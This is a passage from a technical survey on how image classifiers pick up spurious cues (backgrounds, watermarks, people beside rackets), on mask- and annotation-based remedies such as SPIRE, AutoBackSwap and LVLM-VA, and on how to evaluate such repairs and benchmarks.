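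They also tested whether networks had learned the intended rule. In one dataset of simple drawings, foxes have triangular heads, cats have round heads, and both have rectangular bodies. After training, the networks had to classify the heads alone. In another dataset, networks were trained to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, then had to do the same for pentagons cut from triangles. The table shows average accuracy over 30 networks.

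| Training images | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foxes and cats | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 1,000, with one class nine times as common | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| 50 triangles | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

The two-step method helped most when there were few images, and the gradient penalty rarely beat ordinary training. But the tasks had only two classes, the networks had only two or three convolutional layers, and Tao and Shokri tried several settings for their own method while keeping the gradient penalty's weight fixed on the drawings. The features of the blanked copy also partly reflect the fill, a problem Meivar and Avidan measured in large networks. This may matter little for drawings on a plain background and more for photographs.

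### Four ways to use the same mask

These studies used different datasets and different kinds of cue. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, compared several uses of a mask under the same conditions. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. They then added one of three spurious cues:

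- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background photograph from a class that goes with the item of clothing
- a colour cast over the whole image

In training, the cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the shifted test it matched in only 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Each version had 20,000 training images and 5,000 images in each test set. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, adding one of four terms to the ordinary loss:

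| Name | What the added term asks for | Accuracy in the shifted test | Agreement of the map with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Correct label when only the object is visible | Clearest gains, for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Equal probability for all classes when the object is covered | Rarely improved | No consistent change |
| Invariance | Little attribution outside the mask | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
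| Alignment | An attribution map shaped like the mask | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

The sufficiency term resembles Chang and colleagues' factual copies, and the uncertainty term resembles their counterfactual copies. Both terms change the network's input. The other two terms act on the gradient map, which Dembinsky and colleagues rescale so that a network cannot satisfy these terms by shrinking the gradient everywhere.

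Training on the object alone raised accuracy in the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two terms that act on the attribution map raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 points. None of the four methods helped noticeably when the training data had no spurious cue, and gains in the shifted test often came with lower accuracy on images where the cue still predicted the label.

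These gains are optimistic because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each term and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images. In an appendix, they mention tuning on validation data, but the main results use the shifted test. Someone with only the original training data could not choose weights this way, and even with shifted images, they would need a second set to measure the gain fairly. All four terms had the same advantage, so it does not by itself explain why sufficiency did better.

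The results depended as much on the kind of cue as on the method. A mask completely separates a corner square from the clothing and removes most of a background. A colour cast also covers the object, so training on the object alone leaves much of the cue in place. With colour casts, sufficiency gave smaller and less consistent gains, and the two terms that act on the map came closer to matching it.

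### Did the networks change what they use?

Dembinsky and colleagues also showed the networks either the object alone or the cue alone. They measured a network's preference for the object as its accuracy on the object alone minus its accuracy on the cue alone. Sufficiency shifted this preference most reliably, again for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. This test favors sufficiency, because the training copies and the test images show the object on the same plain background. The shifted test doesn't favor sufficiency in this way, and its results support the same conclusion.

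Dembinsky and colleagues made attribution maps with six methods. Three use gradients, and three hide or replace parts of the image and record how the output changes. Invariance and alignment moved the gradient-based maps onto the object much more than they moved the other three. We would expect this if training had changed the gradients more than it changed which parts of the image the network depends on.

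To measure faithfulness, they altered pixels in order of attribution, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. The results followed no general pattern. On strongly correlated backgrounds, sufficiency improved accuracy and the preference for the object, but all six kinds of map became less faithful.

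Training a ResNet18 with all four terms combined, on images with a strongly correlated square, raised its accuracy in the shifted test, made it rely more on the clothing, and moved its maps towards the clothing. But the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the maps more than it changed the network's behaviour, so the maps no longer showed how much the network still used the square. An ordinary network's map can be very faithful because it highlights the square.

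The experiments used small synthetic images and penalised only one kind of gradient map. Penalties on other maps may work better, and natural photographs could give different results. Still, the main finding agrees with Plumb and colleagues' controlled benchmark, where SPIRE also beat methods that constrain gradients or explanations when the correlation was strong.

### When is a penalty still worth using?

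Removing the cue cleanly or training on the object alone is the better first choice when possible, because the network then has to predict correctly without the cue. A penalty is more attractive when editing would damage the image or leave a trace that predicts the label. Penalties have worked best on small cues in a known place, such as the squares in Decoy MNIST, where someone can mark the cue itself instead of everything outside the object.

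It can also supplement training on altered images. The results of Heo and colleagues support this for large irrelevant regions, where random or worst-case changes leave many weak clues in place. However, adding more terms does not always improve results. The combination that Dembinsky and colleagues tested often did worse than sufficiency alone.

If a classifier will be used on the same mix of images it was trained on, giving up the cue may lower its accuracy. CAMAL improved accuracy on ordinary test images, so this loss is not inevitable. However, the CLIP-based method reached similar accuracy, so it is unclear where CAMAL's gains come from.

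Training a classifier to produce attribution maps that highlight the right object means those maps can no longer be used to check what it relies on. For an ordinary classifier, a map that highlights the racket is some evidence that the classifier relies on the racket. But a classifier trained to produce such maps may do so while still relying on the player. Checking this would require removing the player from the image and seeing whether the prediction changes.

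## What must the annotations satisfy, and how good must they be?

Annotations must meet certain conditions to reveal or remove a spurious pattern. For SPIRE, Plumb and colleagues require that one can tell which of the four splits an image belongs to and can edit a copy of it to belong to a different split. Other methods depend on further assumptions, often unstated. The table lists five.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Example of a failure |
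|---|---|---|
| The spurious object belongs to an annotated category | SPIRE, random object removal, feature splitting | The classifier relies on the tennis court, which COCO's original masks do not cover |
| The spurious evidence lies outside the object's mask | Background swaps, blanking, penalties outside the mask | A colour cast covers the object too |
| One can sort images into the right splits | SPIRE, both accuracy gaps, Group DRO, DFR | Annotators overlook a person beside a racket |
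| An edit changes only the intended object and leaves the label known | SPIRE, counterfactual copies, AutoBackSwap | A grey box over the player also hides the racket |
| Someone can tell a spurious pattern from valid context | Every remedy | A classifier uses dining tables to detect forks |

### Cues that no annotation separates

A background swap can remove cues that nobody has annotated, such as the tennis court, but not cues that are part of the object, such as hair volume in the CelebA portraits. It also cannot fully remove a colour cast.

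Attribution maps have a related limit. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size, position or colours, and that they cannot highlight something absent. For example, if a classifier predicts "tie" partly because the image contains no cat, the map cannot show that the cat's absence mattered.

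### Images in the wrong split

A few wrong labels can badly distort the accuracy measured on a small split. By COCO's rounded shares, 10,000 photographs would include 297 of a racket with a person and 3 of a racket without one. If annotators missed the person in 1% of the 297, three images would wrongly move into Just Main and make up half of it. If the classifier were 86.6% accurate on those three, as on the rest of Both, and 41.2% accurate on the three correctly labeled images, its measured accuracy on Just Main would be 63.9%. The recall gap would appear to be 22.7 points instead of 45.4.

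The repair would suffer less from this mistake than the measurement, because SPIRE would add about 250 edited images to the same split.

SPIRE also treats the spurious feature as either present or absent. A spectator in the far stands counts as a person just as the player does, and a hand at the edge of the frame may too. Having several spurious features causes a different problem. One label and three features, each present or absent, produce 16 groups, compared with four for a single feature. Bender and colleagues argue that methods such as DFR perform much worse with several features, because each extra feature divides the rare images into smaller groups.

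### Edits that change too much or too little

If an edit covers the racket as well as the player, the image is still labeled "racket" but no longer shows one. Training on such images would teach the classifier to predict "racket" from the surroundings, which the repair is supposed to prevent.

An edit can also remove too little. If AutoBackSwap leaves part of a bird in the photograph when it cuts the bird out, the inpainting network may use that part to paint a bird again. A lake background that should be empty then contains a waterbird, and some composites will show that waterbird beside a landbird under the label "landbird".

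### Spurious pattern or valid context?

Forks and dining tables often appear together in COCO. Whether a classifier should rely on the table to recognize a fork depends on where people will use the classifier, and no mask contains that information.

Even experts may struggle to say which evidence is valid. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) note in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* that they often learn visual patterns by intuition and may find them hard to describe. The researchers could treat everything outside the lesion as irrelevant in photographs of skin lesions, but in knee X-rays they could rule out only the letter that marks the left or right leg, because the vision-language model they used could not judge which parts of the knee matter.

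### Can removing a spurious feature do harm?

Removing a feature that everyone agrees is spurious can still lower accuracy, and can help some groups while harming others. Two known reasons are that the genuine evidence may be too weak on its own and that the removal may damage it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that harm is possible even when neither is true.

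In one of their examples, three genuine features *a*, *b* and *c* determine the correct answer, and a spurious feature *s* depends on the same three:

correct answer = 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c*

*s* = *a* + 2*b* − 2*c*

The spurious feature therefore adds no information to the genuine ones. The training set has a single example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0, so *s* is 1 and the correct answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in models of this kind.

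Without *s*, the model must put a weight of 2 on *a*, which gives a sum of squares of 4. With *s*, it can put a weight of 1 on each of *a* and *s*, which reduces the sum to 2, so it will use *s*. The table shows the results on two new examples.

| *a*, *b*, *c* | *s* | Correct answer | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

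The training example contains no information about *b* or *c*, so the model without *s* gives them no weight. The model with *s* in effect gives *b* a weight of 2, which is correct, and *c* a weight of −2, which is worse than giving it no weight. Removing *s* therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in *b* and helps a group whose members differ mainly in *c*.

Khani and Liang also prove that the effect of removing a spurious feature can't be predicted from its correlation with the label alone. Even if the two are independent in both training and test data, removing the feature can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features. Balancing the data removes the correlation that leads a classifier to use people to detect rackets, but it does not guarantee that a classifier that ignores people will be more accurate.

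### Earrings and lipstick

Khani and Liang tested the argument on CelebA by training a small network on 1,000 photographs to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label saying whether the person was wearing earrings. "Removing" the spurious feature meant withholding this label, and the earrings stayed visible in the photographs. The experiment is therefore milder than editing the earrings out. With lipstick as Main and earrings as Spurious, the results were:

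| Split | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earring label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Just Main | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Just Spurious | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Withholding the label moved the recall gap from 15.4 points to −1.1 and cut the hallucination gap from 52.1 points to 22.9. But accuracy fell in the Both and Neither groups, which together contain 68% of the photographs, and overall accuracy fell by a point.

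Whether this is a good trade depends on the images the classifier will be used on. Reweighting the splits to the balanced distribution gives 71.8% with the label and 76.8% without it, so removing it gains five points on that distribution. The two versions would score the same if Just Main and Just Spurious together made up about 40% of the photographs instead of 32%, with their relative sizes unchanged.

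If the mix will never change, the removal lowers average accuracy and may not be worthwhile. But accuracy within smaller groups matters too. With the earring label, the network was wrong about two thirds of the people who wore earrings but no lipstick, and those errors would matter to them even if the group remained 3.4% of the total.

The harm that Khani and Liang describe comes from gaps in the training data, so more data should reduce it. In their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the classifier had to name the left digit, and the right digit usually belonged to the same class. The difference between the versions with and without the right digit's label shrank as the training set grew. But a large dataset can still have gaps. COCO, for example, has few images of rackets without people.

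Unlabelled photographs can also help. Khani and Liang used the network with the earring label to predict lipstick in 50,000 unlabelled photographs. They then trained a network without the earring label on these predictions and the original 1,000 photographs. It reached 83.2% overall, almost as high as the network with the label, and kept most of the gain on Just Spurious, at 58.7%. Under their theory, the two networks should make the same predictions, so it does not explain why the groups became more equal.

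### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Suppose a model can use one genuine feature and two spurious ones, and all three equal 1 in the only training example, where the correct answer is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. If someone removes one spurious feature, the weights on the other two rise to 1, so the model depends more on the remaining spurious feature.

On CelebA, Khani and Liang first gave a network labels for both hair colour and earrings. When they withheld the hair-colour label, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

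This makes an incomplete list of categories a more serious problem. If a racket classifier uses both the player and the court, but the court is not annotated, breaking its reliance on players could make it rely more on courts, and SPIRE cannot detect that.

### How many annotations, and how precise?

The best evidence on how many annotations are needed and how precise they must be comes from AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer labelled 287 photographs for it, about 6% of the Waterbirds training set. They also varied the number of labelled images and the fineness of the grid, using the version of Waterbirds where every training image follows the correlation.

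| Grid | Labels per image | Share of the image in each patch | Effect on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 6.3% | Large drop, however many images had labels |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 1.6% | Large drop, however many images had labels |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.4% | Good results with about 287 images |
| Finer | More than 256 | Less than 0.4% | Modest further gain, if enough images had labels |

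More images could not make up for a coarse grid, because a patch that covers 6% of the picture will often contain both bird and background, and the detector cannot learn where the border runs inside it. Finer patches trace the border more closely but are harder to predict, so the detector needs more examples.

Average accuracy changed little except with very coarse grids and very few images, so someone who checked only it could easily accept annotations that were too crude.

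### Why marking too little is worse than marking too much

Annotators must also decide what to do with patches that the bird only partly fills. Roder and Schweighofer simulated three rules by deriving patch labels from the true masks of 287 images:

- **Too little:** mark a patch only if the bird fills it completely.
- **Intermediate:** mark a patch if the bird fills at least a quarter of it.
- **Too much:** mark a patch if it contains even one pixel of the bird.

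Marking too much lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly compared with the intermediate rule. Marking too little lowered average accuracy substantially and worst-group accuracy even more.

The two mistakes can be similar in size. A square object four patches wide that sits half a patch off the grid in both directions has an area of 16 patches, fills 9 completely and touches 25. The strict rule misses 7 patches' worth of object, and the generous rule adds 9 patches' worth of background. The difference in harm must therefore come from what the mistakes do to the training images.

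If the mask is too large, the pasted bird includes a rim of its old background. The rim is still a spurious clue, since water will usually surround a waterbird, but it is small and the model can still learn from the whole bird. AutoBackSwap also uses a strict cutoff when cutting out the bird, which may trim some of the rim.

A mask that is too small cuts off the edges of the bird, which may include the beak and feet that help to identify it. The missing pieces stay in the background, where the inpainting network may extend them into another bird. Because AutoBackSwap pairs birds and backgrounds at random, the leftover pieces of waterbirds appear under both labels. This makes the features the classifier needs less predictive of the label.

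The advice to mark generously does not apply to every method. In SPIRE, the mask shows which object to remove, and a generous mask of the player may also cover the racket. A mask that is too small leaves an arm or a leg, which may still reveal the player. Because both mistakes are harmful, SPIRE needs the locations of both objects.

AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy on Spurious Vehicles was 90.1% with full masks and 87.2% with its learned detector. Roder and Schweighofer take this as evidence that better masks would close most of the remaining gap, but the difference is close to the spread between runs. The masks they call ground truth also probably came from a segmentation model, SAM 3.

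### Masks from a segmentation model

SAM 3 can outline an object from a written prompt, so it can replace much of the manual work. When Roder and Schweighofer prompted it with "dog" on the Spawrious images, it missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of them. The researchers dropped these images from training. Most showed a tiny dog in the distance. Dropping so few images does little harm, but in a dataset with many small objects, the same approach could remove the images in which classifiers rely most on the background.

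Dogs are also an easy case. Roder and Schweighofer expect SAM 3 to do less well on industrial or scientific images that differ from its training data. SAM 3 is also about 30 times the size of the specialised models in their experiments, so it takes more compute to run. Its poor results at telling landbirds from waterbirds suggest prompting it with "bird" and leaving the finer distinction to the classifier.

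A segmentation model can also draw a clean outline around the wrong region. When Koebler and colleagues applied the original SAM to knee X-rays with a letter near the edge, it often put the letter and parts of the knee into one segment. No label for that segment could be right, because it contained both spurious and valid evidence. Where no suitable model exists, a simpler program may be enough. For example, Plumb and colleagues found the coloured stickers in skin photographs by clustering image segments by colour.

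### Editing the representation instead of the image

SPIRE-R, a variant of SPIRE, needs no masks at all, only a label for each image that says whether it contains a person. It edits the list of features that the network passes to its final layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict from these features whether the image contains a person.
2. To "remove" the person, move the features in small steps in the direction that lowers this prediction fastest, until the predicted probability is at most 0.01%.
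3. To "add" a person, move them in the opposite direction until the probability is at least 99.99%.
4. Use the edited features to retrain the network.

Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE-R with SPIRE and feature splitting on the racket classifier, with eight trials each. The figures in brackets are the standard deviations of the change from the ordinary classifier.

| Method | Average precision, original mix | Average precision, balanced | Change in average recall gap | Change in average hallucination gap |
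|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.9% | 79.9% | – | – |
| SPIRE | 92.9% (0.4) | 80.5% (1.3) | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| SPIRE-R | 94.0% (0.6) | 81.0% (1.7) | −9.1% | −44.9% |
| Feature splitting | 92.9% (1.0) | 80.7% (2.2) | −10.4% | −22.3% |

SPIRE-R had the highest balanced average precision, but its gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.7, and the three methods are too close to rank on this measure. The methods differ more in their gaps. SPIRE-R reduced false alarms caused by people more than SPIRE did, but did much less to help the classifier find rackets in images without people.

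One possible reason is that the linear classifier learns from images in which nearly every racket has a player beside it. Its direction for "person" may therefore include some evidence of rackets, so removing the signal for a person also weakens the signal for a racket. Plumb and colleagues add that the procedure changes only the most obvious signal for a person and may leave other information about people in the features.

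### Corrections from a vision-language model

Koebler and colleagues replace masks for each image with a short written description of each class. Their method, LVLM-VA, uses a large vision-language model to turn these descriptions into masks:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since these are more likely to contain an easy spurious cue.
2. Make an attribution map for each image and group the areas with positive scores into clusters.
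3. Show the vision-language model the image, the clusters and the class description, and have it assess whether each cluster covers relevant evidence.
4. Have a language model turn each assessment into a yes or no.
5. Combine the irrelevant clusters into a mask, and retrain the classifier with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on that mask.

The selection step worked well on the knee X-rays, where the researchers had added letters mostly to images of healthy knees. Letters appeared in 56% of the selected images, compared with 25% of a random sample. Clustering the attribution map raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points, compared with 11 for segments from SAM, although the spreads were 6 and 4 points.

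The table shows accuracy on the knee X-rays and on skin photographs in which coloured bandages appeared mostly beside benign lesions. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size, so it needs group labels.

| Method | Knee, average | Knee, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
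| Subsampling | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| DFR | 57.1% | 2.6% | 68.7% | 17.7% |

Of the methods compared, only LVLM-VA raised worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. Both tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score 50%, but the corrected classifier still misclassified about four in five arthritic knees with a letter in the image.

The quality of the corrections depends on the model that makes them. Koebler and colleagues looked at the clusters that overlapped a letter and measured what share of them the system correctly marked as spurious. The share was 87% with GPT-4o, the model they used for their main results, 100% with GPT-5 and 42% with GPT-4o-mini. This measure does not include cases where the system wrongly marks valid evidence as spurious.

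Better verdicts from GPT-5 increased the gain in worst-group accuracy from 16 to 20 points, but accuracy on the worst group was still far below chance. The remaining weakness is therefore probably due to the shape of the clusters, the small number of corrected images or the gradient penalty itself.

LVLM-VA also requires prior knowledge beyond the class descriptions. The prompts, listed in the supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, explicitly identify bandages and letters as spurious, so someone had already found these cues. The method saves the work of marking them in every image, but these experiments do not show that it can discover a cue nobody suspects.

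### Letting a teacher judge generated images

In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), by Bender and colleagues, an image generator changes a training photograph just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. The method does not need a list of cues or a label for each group.

Suppose a classifier predicts blond hair partly by detecting women. Starting from a picture of a blond woman, the generator looks for a small change that makes the classifier predict "not blond", and it may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so CFKD adds the picture to the training set with the label "blond", retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The teacher only has to recognise blond hair, and does not need to know that the classifier was using the person's sex as a cue.

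CFKD avoids several assumptions that masks require. The cue can overlap the object and does not have to belong to an annotated category, and the teacher supplies the label, which an automatic edit might get wrong. The new images also add examples to the rare groups. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets.

CFKD still depends on a generator that can depict the cue and a teacher who can judge the result. In many fields a person can be the teacher, but not for thousands of images at a time, so Bender and colleagues also use two automatic teachers. One is a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, and the other uses masks to check whether the generator changed the right part of the image. Both are useful for experiments, but someone who already had unbiased data or reliable masks could often use them to repair the classifier directly.

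## How can one tell whether a remedy has worked?

A successful repair can look like a failure on a test set with COCO's mix of images. The racket classifier finds 86.6% of rackets that appear with people and 41.2% of those that appear without them. Suppose a repair changed these figures to 80% and 70%. The table shows the share of rackets that the original and repaired classifiers would find in three collections.

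| Rackets without a person | Original classifier | Repaired classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.1% | 79.9% |
| 19% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

COCO matches the first row, so the original classifier would score about six points higher on an ordinary test. The repaired version finds more rackets once about 19% of them appear without people. To judge the repair, one therefore has to know or guess the mix of images the classifier will be used on.

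### Reweighting the four splits

Plumb and colleagues measure accuracy on each split separately, which makes it possible to estimate accuracy on any mix:

accuracy on a mix = sum over the four splits of (share of the mix × accuracy on the split)

With COCO's rounded shares, the racket classifier makes about 67 errors per 10,000 images. On the balanced distribution, it makes about 133, and two thirds of them are rackets it misses because no person is present. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 98.7%, because 97% of the images contain no racket and are easy to classify.

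The formula assumes that the splits differ between collections in size but not in content. Just Main could consist of rackets on benches in one collection and rackets on shop shelves in another, and a classifier may be much less accurate on one kind than the other. The pictures that Plumb and colleagues added from Google Images could differ from COCO's in the same way.

### Averaging the gaps over all thresholds

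The recall gap depends on how confident a classifier must be before it reports a racket. If the threshold is so high that it never reports one, or so low that it always does, the gap is zero. For rare objects, Plumb and colleagues therefore calculate an average recall gap:

1. At each threshold, measure accuracy on Both and on Just Main.
2. Average the two accuracies, which gives the recall on the balanced distribution.
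3. Plot the absolute difference between the two accuracies against this recall.
4. Take the area under the curve.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Both | Just Main | Recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If straight lines join the plotted points, the area is 27 points. The average hallucination gap instead uses the difference between Neither and Just Spurious, plotted against the same recall.

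Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative gaps at different thresholds from cancelling out, but it also hides their direction. A repair could overcorrect and teach the classifier that a person is evidence against a racket, and one could not tell this from the average gap. Chance differences between small splits also add to the area, so even a classifier that ignored people would usually score above zero.

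Plumb and colleagues report the percentage change in each gap because even a small hallucination gap can matter. Cutting the racket classifier's gap from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points counts as a 50% reduction and would prevent about 13 false alarms per 10,000 COCO photographs.

### Better scores without a better classifier

Making a classifier worse can close its recall gap. If the racket classifier found only 41.2% of the rackets that appear with people, its recall gap would be zero, but its recall on the balanced distribution would fall from 63.9% to 41.2%. Accuracy on the worse of the two splits would stay the same, so it would not reveal this drop.

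A milder form of this happened in the controlled benchmark. Random object removal and gradient supervision (which compares the gradient with the difference between paired images) both shrank the gaps substantially, but they also lowered balanced accuracy when *p* was below 0.9.

A classifier can easily pass a test on edited images if it was trained on the same kind of edit. After training on photographs with grey boxes, it may classify such photographs correctly while still relying on the presence of people in ordinary ones. Plumb and colleagues therefore excluded such tests from their comparison. For example, SPIRE trained on grey boxes, so they tested it only on inpainted images.

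A removal test should also include the object that the classifier is meant to detect. A classifier that never reports a racket would pass a test that removed only people, because its answer never changes. It would fail a test that also removed or added rackets, because then the answer should change. When Plumb and colleagues covered Main in images from Both, four of the rival methods changed their predictions less often than the ordinary classifier did, which is a worse result.

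An improved attribution map is even weaker evidence that a remedy has worked, because in experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, penalizing the maps changed them much more than it improved accuracy.

### The cost of testing on natural images

Plumb and colleagues calculate accuracy on the splits and the balanced distribution from natural images only, so that classifiers can't use edit artifacts in the test. The drawback is that the split that matters most has the fewest images. With 30 images of rackets without people, the standard error of accuracy on that split is about nine points. This adds less than 0.1 points of uncertainty to recall on COCO's mix, where only 1% of rackets appear without people, but 4.5 points on a mix where half do.

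Reducing the standard error to two percentage points would take about 600 images of rackets without people. At COCO's rate, finding that many would require collecting 60,000 racket photographs, far more than COCO contains. Searching directly for rare combinations is therefore more practical, even though the search may favour certain kinds of picture.

Testing both classifiers on the same images also helps, because one needs to know how many predictions changed in each direction. Suppose the original classifier finds 12 of 30 rackets and the repaired one finds 18. If the repair fixed six errors and introduced none, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If it fixed ten errors and introduced four new ones, the net gain would be the same, but the probability would be 18%.

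Repeating the training does not solve the problem of small splits. Plumb and colleagues report how much the difference between the repaired and original classifiers varied over eight or sixteen trials. This measures the effect of randomness in training, but each trial uses the same test images, so any peculiarity of those images affects all the trials.

### When one repair strengthens another pattern

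A test that covers only the repaired pattern can miss new problems elsewhere. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces the UrbanCars dataset to measure this. Each picture has a car in the centre, another object on the right and a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars are paired at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows.

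The two cues are independent within each class, so both match the car in 90.25% of training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often. Li and colleagues calculate accuracy on the training mix and measure how far it drops when the background, the object or both are unusual for the car. The table shows these drops in percentage points, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

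| Method | Cue labels used in training | Accuracy on training mix | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | Object only | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
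| Chang and colleagues | None | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for the object only, Group DRO almost eliminated the drop in accuracy for unusual objects but doubled the drop for unusual backgrounds. A researcher who tested only for the object would have called this a success. Accuracy on cars with both an unusual object and an unusual background also rose, from 28.4% to 40.8%, so testing the hardest cases would not have revealed the problem either. Li and colleagues therefore report three separate drops instead of worst-group accuracy alone.

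The size of the effect varied. DFR with object labels increased the background drop by only about four points, and Chang and colleagues' method increased it by less than one point, a difference that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, had the smallest drops for unusual backgrounds and for cars with both cues unusual. It trains one final layer on ordinary images and another for each known cue, on images with that cue altered. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration an image shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the altered training images are made by pasting cars and objects onto new backgrounds, much like the test images, so the method has the same advantage there that AutoBackSwap has on Waterbirds.

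### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of those in the validation set do. Testing on the validation set therefore cannot show that a classifier relies on the watermark to recognise cartons.

To test for this, they placed a similar transparent watermark on every validation image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark could have caused some of this loss by obscuring the object, but that would not explain the 40-point rise in accuracy on cartons. An English watermark lowered overall accuracy by only about six points, which also suggests the network had learned something about the Chinese characters.

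Larger models from that period relied on the watermark less. When it was added to images, three versions of CLIP lost 3.6 to 4.9 points of accuracy overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found the same kind of watermark on carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models.

When a ResNet-50's final layer was retrained, adding random watermarks to the training images cut the overall accuracy loss caused by a watermark from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Training on images with altered textures, or on objects with new backgrounds, reduced reliance on the targeted cue but increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so this increase amounts to three images. The results on UrbanCars are much stronger evidence that reducing reliance on one spurious cue can increase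 reliance on another.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Even a careful test on one dataset may reveal little about how well a remedy will work on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, and across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Yadav and colleagues list DFR as nearly the best on NICO++, but only for telling foxes from wolves.

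Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark:

- **Ordinary training fails.** Its accuracy must differ between groups, or there is nothing to repair.
- **The benchmark separates methods.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly, and agreement should weaken as the problems become less alike.

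The third requirement needs a measure of what makes two problems similar. Bell and colleagues train one network in the ordinary way and another that gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. They then compare the two networks on the worst group in the test set:

*K* = log [*P*(correct labels | reweighted network) ÷ *P*(correct labels | ordinary network)]

If the ordinary network gives the correct label of an image a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted network gives it 0.8, the ratio is 4 and *K* is about 1.4. A high *K* means the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. *K* also depends on how easily a network can learn the cue and the label, unlike a measure based only on how often they occur together. *K* fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

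The table shows six image benchmarks. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
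| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
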